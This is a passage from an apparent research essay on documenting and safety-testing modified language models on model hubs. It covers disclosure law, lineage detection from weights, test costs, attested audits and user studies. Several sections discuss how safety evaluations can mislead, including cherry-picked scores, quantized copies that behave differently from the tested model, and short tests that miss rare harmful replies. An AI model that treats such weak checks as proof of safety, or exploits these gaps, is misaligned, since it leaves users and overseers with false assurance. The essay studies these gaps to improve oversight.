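The most serious problem for model variants is that there may be nobody responsible for documenting a modification below the one-third threshold. Orrick notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who is responsible, but it interprets the duty as implicitly staying with the original provider unless the modifier releases the model under its own name or trademark. Fine-tuners on a hub usually publish under their own account names, but it is unclear whether that makes them providers, and the guidelines suggest that it usually doesn't.

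Leaving the duty with the original provider would not work on a model hub. Most people who build variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, have presumably never been in touch with Alibaba, and the Act doesn't oblige them to tell it what they changed. Orrick suggests that providers require this disclosure by contract, along with audit rights and limits on modifications. This could work between two companies with a commercial licence. But a provider that put strict limits on modification into an open licence could lose the open-source exemption, which depends on everyone being free to modify the model.

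The Commission describes the one-third rule as primarily forward-looking, admits that few modifications may currently meet it, and says it may change its approach. Lowering the threshold would not be enough. To cover the 100-million-token example, it would have to fall from a third of the original computation to less than 1/150,000. The rule would then cover a huge number of harmless fine-tunes and still miss quantized and merged models.

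A better approach would keep the content of the duty and change what triggers it. The Act's preamble already describes roughly the right document for a variant, an addition to the existing documentation that covers only the modification and any new training data. The law could require this from anyone who distributes a modified model commercially, or from any publisher whose variant passes a certain number of downloads. The tutor's fine-tuner would then have to describe the dialogues, and whoever quantized it would have to name the parent and the method. Neither would have to test the result unless lawmakers also required evaluation results. A compulsory test would burden a hobbyist far more than writing a paragraph about data, but requiring publishers to state whether they had run one would add almost no work.

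## The case for testing the model instead of relying on its card

A fourth position is that assessors should depend less on publishers and examine the model itself. The other three, templates, platform rules and laws, all try to get publishers to write more. Publishers write their own cards and usually nobody checks them, but anyone can download the weights and see how the model behaves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of ways to check what AI developers have done, rates developers' self-reported test results as giving "very little confidence" by themselves. Toh and Jain write that no mechanism exists for evaluating variants before people use them.

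The position rests on four claims:

- Written disclosure is a poor way to inform people, even when the law requires it.
- What publishers say about their models is sometimes wrong.
- Outsiders can learn what they need from the model's files.
- Testing is cheap enough to cover every model that many people use.

### The argument against mandated disclosure

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010 working paper, published in a law review in 2011) found several hundred disclosure statutes in just three American states. Those required to disclose include mortgage lenders, surgeons, pawnbrokers and dog breeders. The paper reviewed the research on such rules and concluded that they generally fail, and that their costs usually exceed their benefits even where they seem to work. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, wrote that disclosure "does not work,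 cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

Critics of disclosure argue that it is bound to fail because it depends on a long series of people doing their part. Lawmakers must ask for the right facts, the discloser must collect them and state them clearly, and the reader must notice, understand and use them. Suppose a model card is useful only if five such steps all succeed, and each succeeds 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. The card is then useful only about 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵).

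One reply is that model cards have more skilled readers. Ben-Shahar and Schneider are mainly concerned with rules that protect "the naïve in dealing with the sophisticated", such as a patient choosing a cancer treatment for the first time. A software developer may choose models several times a year and can have a language model search fifty cards for any mention of minors. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* also argues that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overlook many situations in which disclosure seems to work.

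The reply about skilled readers is fair, but it covers only the last few steps of disclosure. Most of the gaps on the hub arise earlier, when publishers don't collect the information or don't write it down, and skilled readers can't fill those gaps by reading the card. The failure of disclosure also doesn't show that testing would do better. Testing has many steps too, since someone has to choose suitable prompts, run the model with the right settings, judge the replies correctly and act on the result.

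### Claims that fail on a retest

Publishers can mislead readers without writing anything false. *Safetywashing* (2024) uses its title to mean presenting gains in ability as progress on safety. Scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general ability, so a larger model can look safer even if nobody worked on its safety. Publishers can also run many tests and report only the good results. If fine-tuning had no effect and each of ten scores was independently as likely to rise as to fall by chance, at least one would rise 99.9 percent of the time (1 − 0.5¹⁰).

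Readers can rarely verify a model's safety from its documentation. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) finds that AI companies typically publish scores and selected examples, but not enough for an outsider to rerun the evaluation. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with a report on what happens when someone deliberately fine-tunes the model to cause harm, which would help anyone assessing its variants. Casper and colleagues note that other developers may have run such tests without mentioning them.

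The AI search company Perplexity said that it had removed political censorship from R1-1776, its version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. That was apparently true of the model Perplexity tested, but not of the one its customers used. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) tested a version with 70 billion parameters. A quantized 8-bit copy refused ten groups of topics, and when asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, it replied that it could not answer. The unquantized 16-bit model refused none of the ten. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the unquantized model during development but ran a quantized version in its own service.

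Another team got a different result. *R1dacted* (2025) sent Perplexity's service 10,030 prompts that the original R1 censors and found no sign of censorship in the replies. The two teams may have tested different models, or Perplexity may have replaced the quantized version between the tests. Nothing suggests that Perplexity meant to deceive anyone. The case supports testing the exact file that people will use, but one case can't show how often publishers' claims are wrong.

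### What outsiders can measure

Outsiders can send prompts to a public model without its publisher's help. Han and Takahashi used 12,538 prompts from 15 public benchmarks covering general ability, help with cyberattacks, and harmful and innocent requests. All seven of their Llama variants scored 1.9 to 12.5 points lower than Meta's chat model on knowledge and reasoning. CyberXP_Agent, a variant for assessing cyber threats, scored 9.9 points lower on those tests but 16.2 points better at withholding help with cyberattacks, the opposite of what a buyer might have guessed from its name.

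The researchers still depended on documentation, both to find the variants and to know which parent to compare them with.

Reuel and colleagues found that outsiders do most of the testing of well-known models after release, but their study left out models fine-tuned for a particular use, such as the homework tutor. The EU's AI Office can also evaluate general-purpose models, but it has little reason to choose a hobbyist's fine-tune.

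The tutor's developer can test the model for the planned application, which no card does. None of the 15 benchmarks focuses on conversations with teenagers. The developer could write 200 messages that a 14-year-old might send, about homework, dieting, a cruel classmate or wanting to disappear, and read the replies in a day or two.

### Finding a model's parent from its weights

Several research teams have developed ways to identify a variant's parent without trusting the metadata. *modelDNA* describes one that works on an ordinary laptop:

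1. The program reads the list of weight matrices at the start of the model's file. From each matrix's role, layer and size, it calculates 32 positions and reads 16,384 consecutive weights at each. These positions are the same for any two models of the same shape. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this means downloading 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes.
2. It compares the sampled weights x with those of a possible parent, y, by calculating their cosine similarity, (x · y) / (|x| |y|). Models trained separately score near 0, because they start from different random numbers. A fine-tune usually scores close to 1, because fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.
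3. It calculates three further measures of similarity. One uses the matrices' singular values, which stay the same if someone rotates or reorders the weights to disguise their origin.
4. A formula fitted to examples with known answers turns the four measures into a probability for each of 37 base models in a database.
5. The program reports a match at 0.90 or above and calls anything from 0.50 to 0.90 inconclusive.

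In a test on 13 models whose makers had documented the parent, the program ranked the right parent first every time. It also reported no matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. These results are excellent, but the sample is small. Even if the true rate of false matches were about 2.8 percent, there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 107 comparisons (0.972¹⁰⁷ ≈ 0.05), so the test can't rule out a rate that would produce thousands of false matches across the hub.

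Other recent methods also do well on small benchmarks. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, separated fine-tuned, pruned and quantized descendants from unrelated models without error, and correctly sorted ten public LLaMA-2 models into three relatives and seven non-relatives. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) measures the probability each model assigns to certain texts instead of using the weights, because a fine-tuned model inherits its parent's close fit to the parent's training examples. The method recovered family trees on a benchmark of 25 and did better than the others in the study.

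The methods can also recover the recipe of a merge. Since a merge is roughly a weighted average of its parents, so are its sampled weights:

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + α₃x₃, with α₁ + α₂ + α₃ = 1.

*modelDNA* estimated the proportions of the three parent models in a merge called Monarch-7B as 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, where the maker had published 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. But the user has to supply the list of possible parents, and an incomplete list gives misleading proportions.

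Such a program could probably identify the laboratory's chat model as the homework tutor's parent if that model was in the database. It couldn't reliably detect fine-tuning done before quantization, because rounding to 4 bits changes the weights about as much as light fine-tuning does. It might also fail to distinguish two similar releases of the parent, as happened with versions 0.1 and 0.3 of Mistral-7B. The weights also wouldn't show whether a commercial model wrote the tutoring dialogues.

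Finding every link in every lineage would be much harder. Checking the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads against 37 base models takes about 3.6 million quick comparisons, but checking them all against one another takes 4.8 billion. Casper and colleagues consider mapping a whole hub infeasible with current methods.

### The cost of testing every popular model

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, puts the cost of a basic automated safety test at about $0.06 per model. In the test, another language model judges three replies to each of 225 harmful prompts, using about 1,800 tokens per reply, including the judging. With 50 replies to each prompt, the test costs $0.95.

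These prices come to about 5 cents per million tokens. This low price assumes that a company already runs the model and shares the cost among many customers, but most variants have no host. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) paid $1.20 per million tokens to run a small Llama model on a rented graphics card. The table applies both prices to the 97,940 models.

| Test | Price per million tokens | Cost per model | Cost for 97,940 models |
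|---|---|---|---|
| 3 replies per prompt | About $0.05 | $0.06 | $5,900 |
| 3 replies per prompt | $1.20 | $1.46 | $143,000 |
| 50 replies per prompt | About $0.05 | $0.95 | $93,000 |
| 50 replies per prompt | $1.20 | $24.30 | $2.4 million |

Larger models and longer answers cost more. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of security flaws in AI-written code, budgeted $600 for eight commercial models, or $75 for each model's 11,900 programs. At that price, testing all 97,940 models would cost $7.3 million. But many of the models generate images, recognise speech or classify text, so they need different tests or no tests of this kind.

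Even the highest of these figures is small for a company that Nvidia is buying for almost $13 billion. A basic test also costs far less than documentation, since a good card takes someone 40 minutes to write. The engineering is harder. Casper and colleagues list testing thousands of models as an unsolved problem because the models have so many different architectures and new ones arrive constantly. A hub would need software that can load nearly all of them correctly without human help.

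### What tests miss

The tutor's developer can't learn from a test whether the tutoring dialogues included real pupils' conversations, whether the fine-tuner meant the model for adults, or which licence applies.

Test results also depend on how failure is defined, so readers need to know the definition. Broadwater compared Google's Gemma 3N with gpt-oss-20b on the same 90 prompts, using 100 replies to each. When only harmful replies counted as failures, Gemma failed 4.2 times as often as gpt-oss. Also counting replies that didn't clearly refuse raised the ratio to 11.4. Adding incoherent replies lowered it to 2.5, because they made up 6.1 percent of gpt-oss's replies. Under the stricter definitions, a reply to a harmful request passes only if it explicitly refuses, so a tutor that answered a worrying message with kindness and a helpline number might fail.

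Settings that suit one model can spoil the results of another. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* changed an existing test because its 2,048-token limit was too short for models that reason before they answer. *EvalCards* recommends that reports name the languages tested, because a claim to support many languages doesn't show which ones were tested. Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuned models' scores also vary between runs. An outsider's test therefore needs documentation too, because a score without it is hardly better than an unexplained score on a card.

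Short tests will often miss rare failures. The formula for false matches also applies here, with p as the chance that a reply is harmful. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), which concerns repeated training runs, requires 59 runs without a failure to support a failure rate below 5 percent, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If each reply were an independent trial, 675 clean replies would support a rate below about 0.44 percent. At that rate, a site whose pupils send 10,000 comparable messages a day could still get up to 44 harmful replies daily.

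Broadwater argues that short tests make models look safer than they are. With three replies per prompt, Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1, but with 100 replies per prompt, 19.5 percent of its replies failed. More replies should make an average more precise without systematically lowering it. Under the short test's scoring rule, Gemma would have scored about 0.88 on the longer test, so something besides the number of replies probably differed. Repeating prompts does reveal which ones a model usually refuses but occasionally answers.

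Repeating 225 single questions, however often, also can't reveal a problem that appears only in long conversations, such as the tutor's flirting.

### Signed and attested records

A possible middle course is for the publisher to supply the test result along with evidence that readers can check. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that works as follows:

1. The tester and the publisher load the test program, the prompts and the model into a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer that even the computer's owner can't read or alter.
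2. The system calculates a hash of each item. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the file.
3. It runs the test and signs a statement that links the hashes to the score.
4. It publishes the signed statement in a public log.

Anyone who downloads the tutor can calculate the file's hash and look it up in the log. A match proves that this exact file got this score on this test. A publisher couldn't pass off the parent's result as the variant's, because the hashes would differ. Readers could also notice if someone replaced the weights and left the old result on the card.

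The same system can prove that one file is a quantized copy of another. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that testing the copy could then replace testing the full model. That is risky, given how much safety changed in some of the quantized copies Kadadekar tested.

An attested record doesn't show that the test was good, and the publisher could have tried ten tests in private and attested only the best result. Users also have to trust the maker of the secure hardware, which was Amazon in the prototype. The prototype was slow and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as the ordinary graphics card, though the researchers expect an overhead as low as fivefold with suitable hardware.

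Attestation matters less for public models than for closed ones, because a sceptic can download a public model and repeat the test. Its main advantage on a hub is that the test prompts can stay secret, so publishers can't train their models to pass.

Signed records made during training could cover some of what tests miss. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a tool that produces a signed AIBOM containing hashes of the datasets and details of the training environment. Such a record could link the tutor to a specific set of dialogues, but the developer would still have to see them to know whether they were suitable. According to Casper and colleagues, cryptographic proofs that a developer trained a model in a particular way still require too much computation for large models.

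Publishers could adopt part of this now, without special hardware. If they put the hash of the tested file beside each result on a card, the tutor's developer could check in seconds whether the result applied to the 4-bit file, the fine-tune or the laboratory's original. The developer would still have to trust the publisher's score or rerun the test.

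## Whether downstream developers use what cards say

A signed test result doesn't protect anyone if the developers who download the model never read it. Anyone who proposes templates, platform rules or legal duties has to assume that someone will read the added documentation and choose differently because of it. Few experiments have tested this assumption. Bhat and colleagues tested their DocML tool on people who write model cards rather than on those who read them. Liang and colleagues counted downloads for 42 models and called for research on other effects.

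### A risk report built from other models' cards

Rao and colleagues ran the most direct tests of how readers respond. They found that only 14 percent of cards covered risks and that nearly all of those copied another card. They then worked with 16 AI developers to design something better. The developers said they usually looked at the technical parts of a card and often overlooked the risks. One expected few people to read a whole section of text about risks. The developers wanted a short, ranked list of risks tied to particular uses, with advice on what to do about each.

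The resulting program, RiskRAG, writes such a list in five steps:

1. It compares the model's description with 2,672 model cards that have distinct risk sections and with 649 recorded incidents in which AI systems failed or caused harm. It selects the closest matches, for example the ten nearest cards.
2. A language model, GPT-4o, turns the risks in these texts into short phrases, such as "undermines user trust by providing inappropriate suggestions".
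3. Another tool proposes likely uses of the model. RiskRAG keeps four and matches each risk to the uses it affects.
4. RiskRAG adds ways to reduce each risk, also taken from similar models' cards.
5. It ranks the risks, giving priority to those that affect several uses or have already caused real harm.

Rao and colleagues checked the first two steps on popular models with carefully written cards. With ten matches per model, the program found about 75 percent of the risks the publishers had listed, but only about 20 percent of the risks it found were on the models' own cards. The researchers read the results for ten models and judged most of the additional risks relevant. Some were wrong, such as a warning that a model could be used to create misleading images when it can't create images at all.

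For the homework tutor, RiskRAG might find an incident in which a chatbot harmed a teenager, so the developer would know what to test first. But RiskRAG doesn't test the model itself, so it would probably produce almost the same report for the fine-tune and the 4-bit copy, even if only the copy had stopped refusing harmful requests.

### Preferences and decisions

In the first user study, 50 AI developers each read two reports on language models, one from RiskRAG and one made up of the risk sections of an ordinary model card. After reading each one, they wrote an email asking their manager to approve the model for a hiring chatbot. They rated the RiskRAG report higher for covering a wide range of risks (4.46 against 3.40 out of 5) and for offering clear ways to reduce them (4.08 against 3.08). They did not rate it significantly higher for how easy the risks were to understand or how relevant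 they were to hiring. Overall, 74 percent preferred the RiskRAG report.

This study could not show whether a report changes a decision, because its instructions required every participant to ask for approval, even those who thought the model unfit for hiring.

In the second study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals each picked two models, one to describe photographs for a media company's web pages and one to transcribe speech for subtitles. For each task, participants first chose between two models based on short descriptions. Then they read about a real incident, such as a system that had labelled a Black couple as gorillas, along with risk reports on both models. Finally, they could change their choice and had to explain it. Everyone used RiskRAG for one task and the ordinary risk sections for the other.

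Three of the researchers scored the final explanations on the number of risks, the number of ways to reduce them, and the quality of the argument.

| | Developers | Designers | Media professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with RiskRAG | Significantly better on all three measures | Significantly more risks and better arguments | No significant improvement |
| Changed their choice: RiskRAG / ordinary card | 82% / 76% | 70% / 62% | No increase with RiskRAG |
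| Preferred RiskRAG | 58% | 63% | 70% |

Participants' preference for RiskRAG was a poor guide to whether their reasoning improved. The media professionals liked RiskRAG most, but their explanations did not improve significantly. The developers' explanations improved on every measure, but only 22 of the 38 developers preferred it. If they had chosen at random, a majority at least that large would occur about one time in five.

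The differences in changed choices are small. Among developers, 31 people (82 percent) changed their choice with RiskRAG, and 29 (76 percent) did with the ordinary cards. Among designers, the difference was three people.

More strikingly, 29 of 38 developers switched models after reading ordinary risk sections. People may take risk information seriously once they see it, but these developers had also just read about an alarming incident and been invited to reconsider. Some may have guessed that the researchers expected a change. No group read only about the incident, so it is unclear how much the cards contributed.

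The study also cannot show that anyone chose better, because Rao and colleagues deliberately paired models with comparable strengths and risks. This was a sensible way to study how people argue, but it means that switching models was neither an improvement nor a mistake.

Developers and media professionals also became less confident in their choices after reading the reports, which was arguably correct because the two models were equally good. Rao and colleagues link the larger drop in confidence with RiskRAG to more cautious thinking, but the difference between the two kinds of report was not statistically significant.

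At least some readers hold missing information against the publisher, as Grossman's theory predicts. One developer said that an ordinary report seemed to be "actually hiding information about its risks".

Participants in these studies had to read the reports, which developers at work do not have to do. Suppose a good card would prevent ten bad choices if all 100 developers in a group read it. If only one in five read it, the card would prevent two.

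### What people ask about models

The discussion pages on Hugging Face, where anyone can ask about a model, give some idea of what people want to know when nobody has set them a task. In January 2024, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, whose team later built MCGenie, studied these pages in *Answering User Questions about Machine Learning Models through Standardized Model Cards*. They collected 11,278 discussions that contained questions and used software to group them by topic.

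| Group of topics | Discussions | Typical subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Setup and performance | 2,019 | Maximum input length, prompt format, speed |
| Errors | 1,687 | Models that won't load, too little memory |
| Help with use | 1,503 | Image generation, licences, downloads |
| Training and evaluation | 1,226 | Datasets, test scores, fine-tuning |
| Other versions | 1,053 | Quantized copies, larger or smaller models |
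| No clear topic | 3,790 | |

Of the 31 topics, only censorship of sexual and similar content was close to safety. It accounted for 63 discussions, or 0.6 percent, and some of those may have come from people who wanted fewer restrictions.

The researchers also read a random sample and found 419 separate questions. A card that followed the standard template would have answered 178 of them, or 42.5 percent. Almost half of these 178 concerned basic details such as the training procedure, the licence or the type of model. Another 38 were about intended use, 27 about training data, and 25 about test results, test data or metrics. None belonged under ethical considerations or caveats. (A question about whether a model is suitable for children could have counted as one about intended use.)

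Most of the remaining questions were practical. For example, 82 people asked how to run or prompt the model, which the template doesn't cover. Publishers would therefore prevent more questions by adding a working code example than by adding a safety test.

In 22 cases, the answer was already available when the person asked. Some of these answers were in the model's tags or on the base model's card, where a user of a variant might not think to look. These cases make up about an eighth of the questions that a standard card could answer, so in most cases the information was missing rather than overlooked. The count excludes people who didn't need to ask because they found the answer on a card.

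Developers can't rely on asking questions to make up for missing documentation. About 31 percent of the discussions got no reply, and a question still unanswered after a day would probably never get one. Discussions in which the publisher took part had a median of two replies, while the rest typically had none. If the tutor's developer asks whether anyone tested the 4-bit file with questions about self-harm, the person who made the file may be the only one who can answer.

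*When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of 662 discussions about 38 popular models, found the same priorities. The most common subjects were permission to download restricted models (85 discussions), running a model from code (61), deployment (60) and output quality (53). Only seven discussions were about training data and 12 about benchmarks. Four, again 0.6 percent, were about bias or moderation, and two of those were mostly complaints that content rules were too strict. The share about bias or moderation may be somewhat higher in reality, because the researchers left out models whose pages were mainly political debates, including Perplexity's R1-1776.

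These numbers mean that publishers get very few requests for safety information, but they don't show that developers are indifferent to safety. People ask for help when they are stuck. A developer can't continue with a model that won't load, but can launch a product without safety results. Some developers may run their own tests or expect no useful answer from a stranger. Others may not know what to ask, as an interviewee in *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) said of people without training in machine learning.

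### How developers choose a model

Interviews can reveal considerations that users don't raise on discussion pages. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, interviewed 12 Hugging Face users who had each published between four and 2,500 models. The interviewees described a similar process with four stages. First, they decided whether an existing model could do the job, given requirements such as speed, size and licence. Then they selected a candidate, evaluated it on their own task, and deployed it. If the evaluation went badly, they could go back and choose another model.

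The interviewees valued some of the information that belongs on a card, such as dataset details and a table of test results. They also complained of missing information and of models that performed worse than their publishers claimed, which helps explain why they did their own evaluation. Such evaluation might catch a false claim about accuracy, but it wouldn't reveal weakened refusals unless the developer tested for them.

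Many of the 12 used reputation as a shortcut and chose models from leading companies such as Google and Meta, partly because they believed these companies had cleaned their data carefully. Relying on reputation may be reasonable for a company's own release, but it is risky for a variant that strangers have modified.

Wu and colleagues suggest that people download quantized models as convenient versions of familiar models without valuing them as separate releases. In their study, quantized models made up 14.7 percent of the most liked group and 31.1 percent of the least liked, but the difference almost disappeared when the researchers grouped models by downloads. If this interpretation is right, many users may never read the quantized copy's own card.

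*Interactive Model Cards* also reports an interviewee's comment that some people read all the documentation first, while others read it only when they "run into a challenge". The interviewee wondered how many would read a whole card in advance at work. A developer who reads the card only after seeing an error message loses an hour or two, but if an AI tutor flirts with pupils, the first sign of a problem may be a complaint from a parent.

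Chae and colleagues found no link between downloads and safety keywords, and conclude that user demand does not drive safety documentation. The evidence from the discussion pages is consistent with this conclusion.

This leaves how developers choose ready-made variants largely unexplored. Only one of Jiang and colleagues' interviewees described using a quantized model. More recent work has focused on the problems developers face when using a model. *From Release to Adoption* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025), for instance, sorts these problems into seven categories, including model usage, performance and output quality.

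### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies measured whether fuller cards lead to fewer unsafe deployments. To find out, researchers would need models whose safety they already knew, so that some choices were better than others. An experiment could work like this:

1. The researchers test many variants of one chat model and select four that are equally good at tutoring. Two refuse harmful requests as reliably as the original, and two don't.
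2. They ask developers to build a homework tutor for teenagers with one of the four, without saying that the study is about safety. Participants may run tests, use coding agents or skip the cards, as they would at work.
3. They randomly assign each participant to one of three groups. The first sees the cards as published. The second sees the same cards with the true safety results for each file, and the third sees them with general safety warnings of the same length.
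4. They record who opened the cards, which variant each person chose, and whether the finished tutor gives harmful answers.

The third group matters because any difference between the first two could come from the mere presence of a safety section. If general warnings reassured people, the third group might even do worse than the first.

If the published cards gave no clue, about half of the first group would choose an unsafe variant. The number of people needed in each group, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a change at the usual 5 percent significance level, is roughly

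n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of two groups that choose an unsafe variant. Detecting a fall from 50 to 30 percent would take about 90 people per group, and a fall from 50 to 40 percent about 384. Rao and colleagues' final study had 115 participants altogether, so it would take a considerably larger study to detect a modest effect.

Hugging Face could run a version with real users. It could test popular variants, then show the results immediately for half of the model families and three months later for the other half. It would have to assign whole families to each half, because a warning on one variant's page would push users towards other variants in the same family. It would then measure the share of each family's downloads that went to unsafe variants. Since people don't deploy every model they download, it would also have to ask a sample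 of users what they built.

The drawback is that Hugging Face would know about dangerous models and say nothing for three months. It could publish the worst results immediately, but the experiment would then leave out the models for which a warning matters most.
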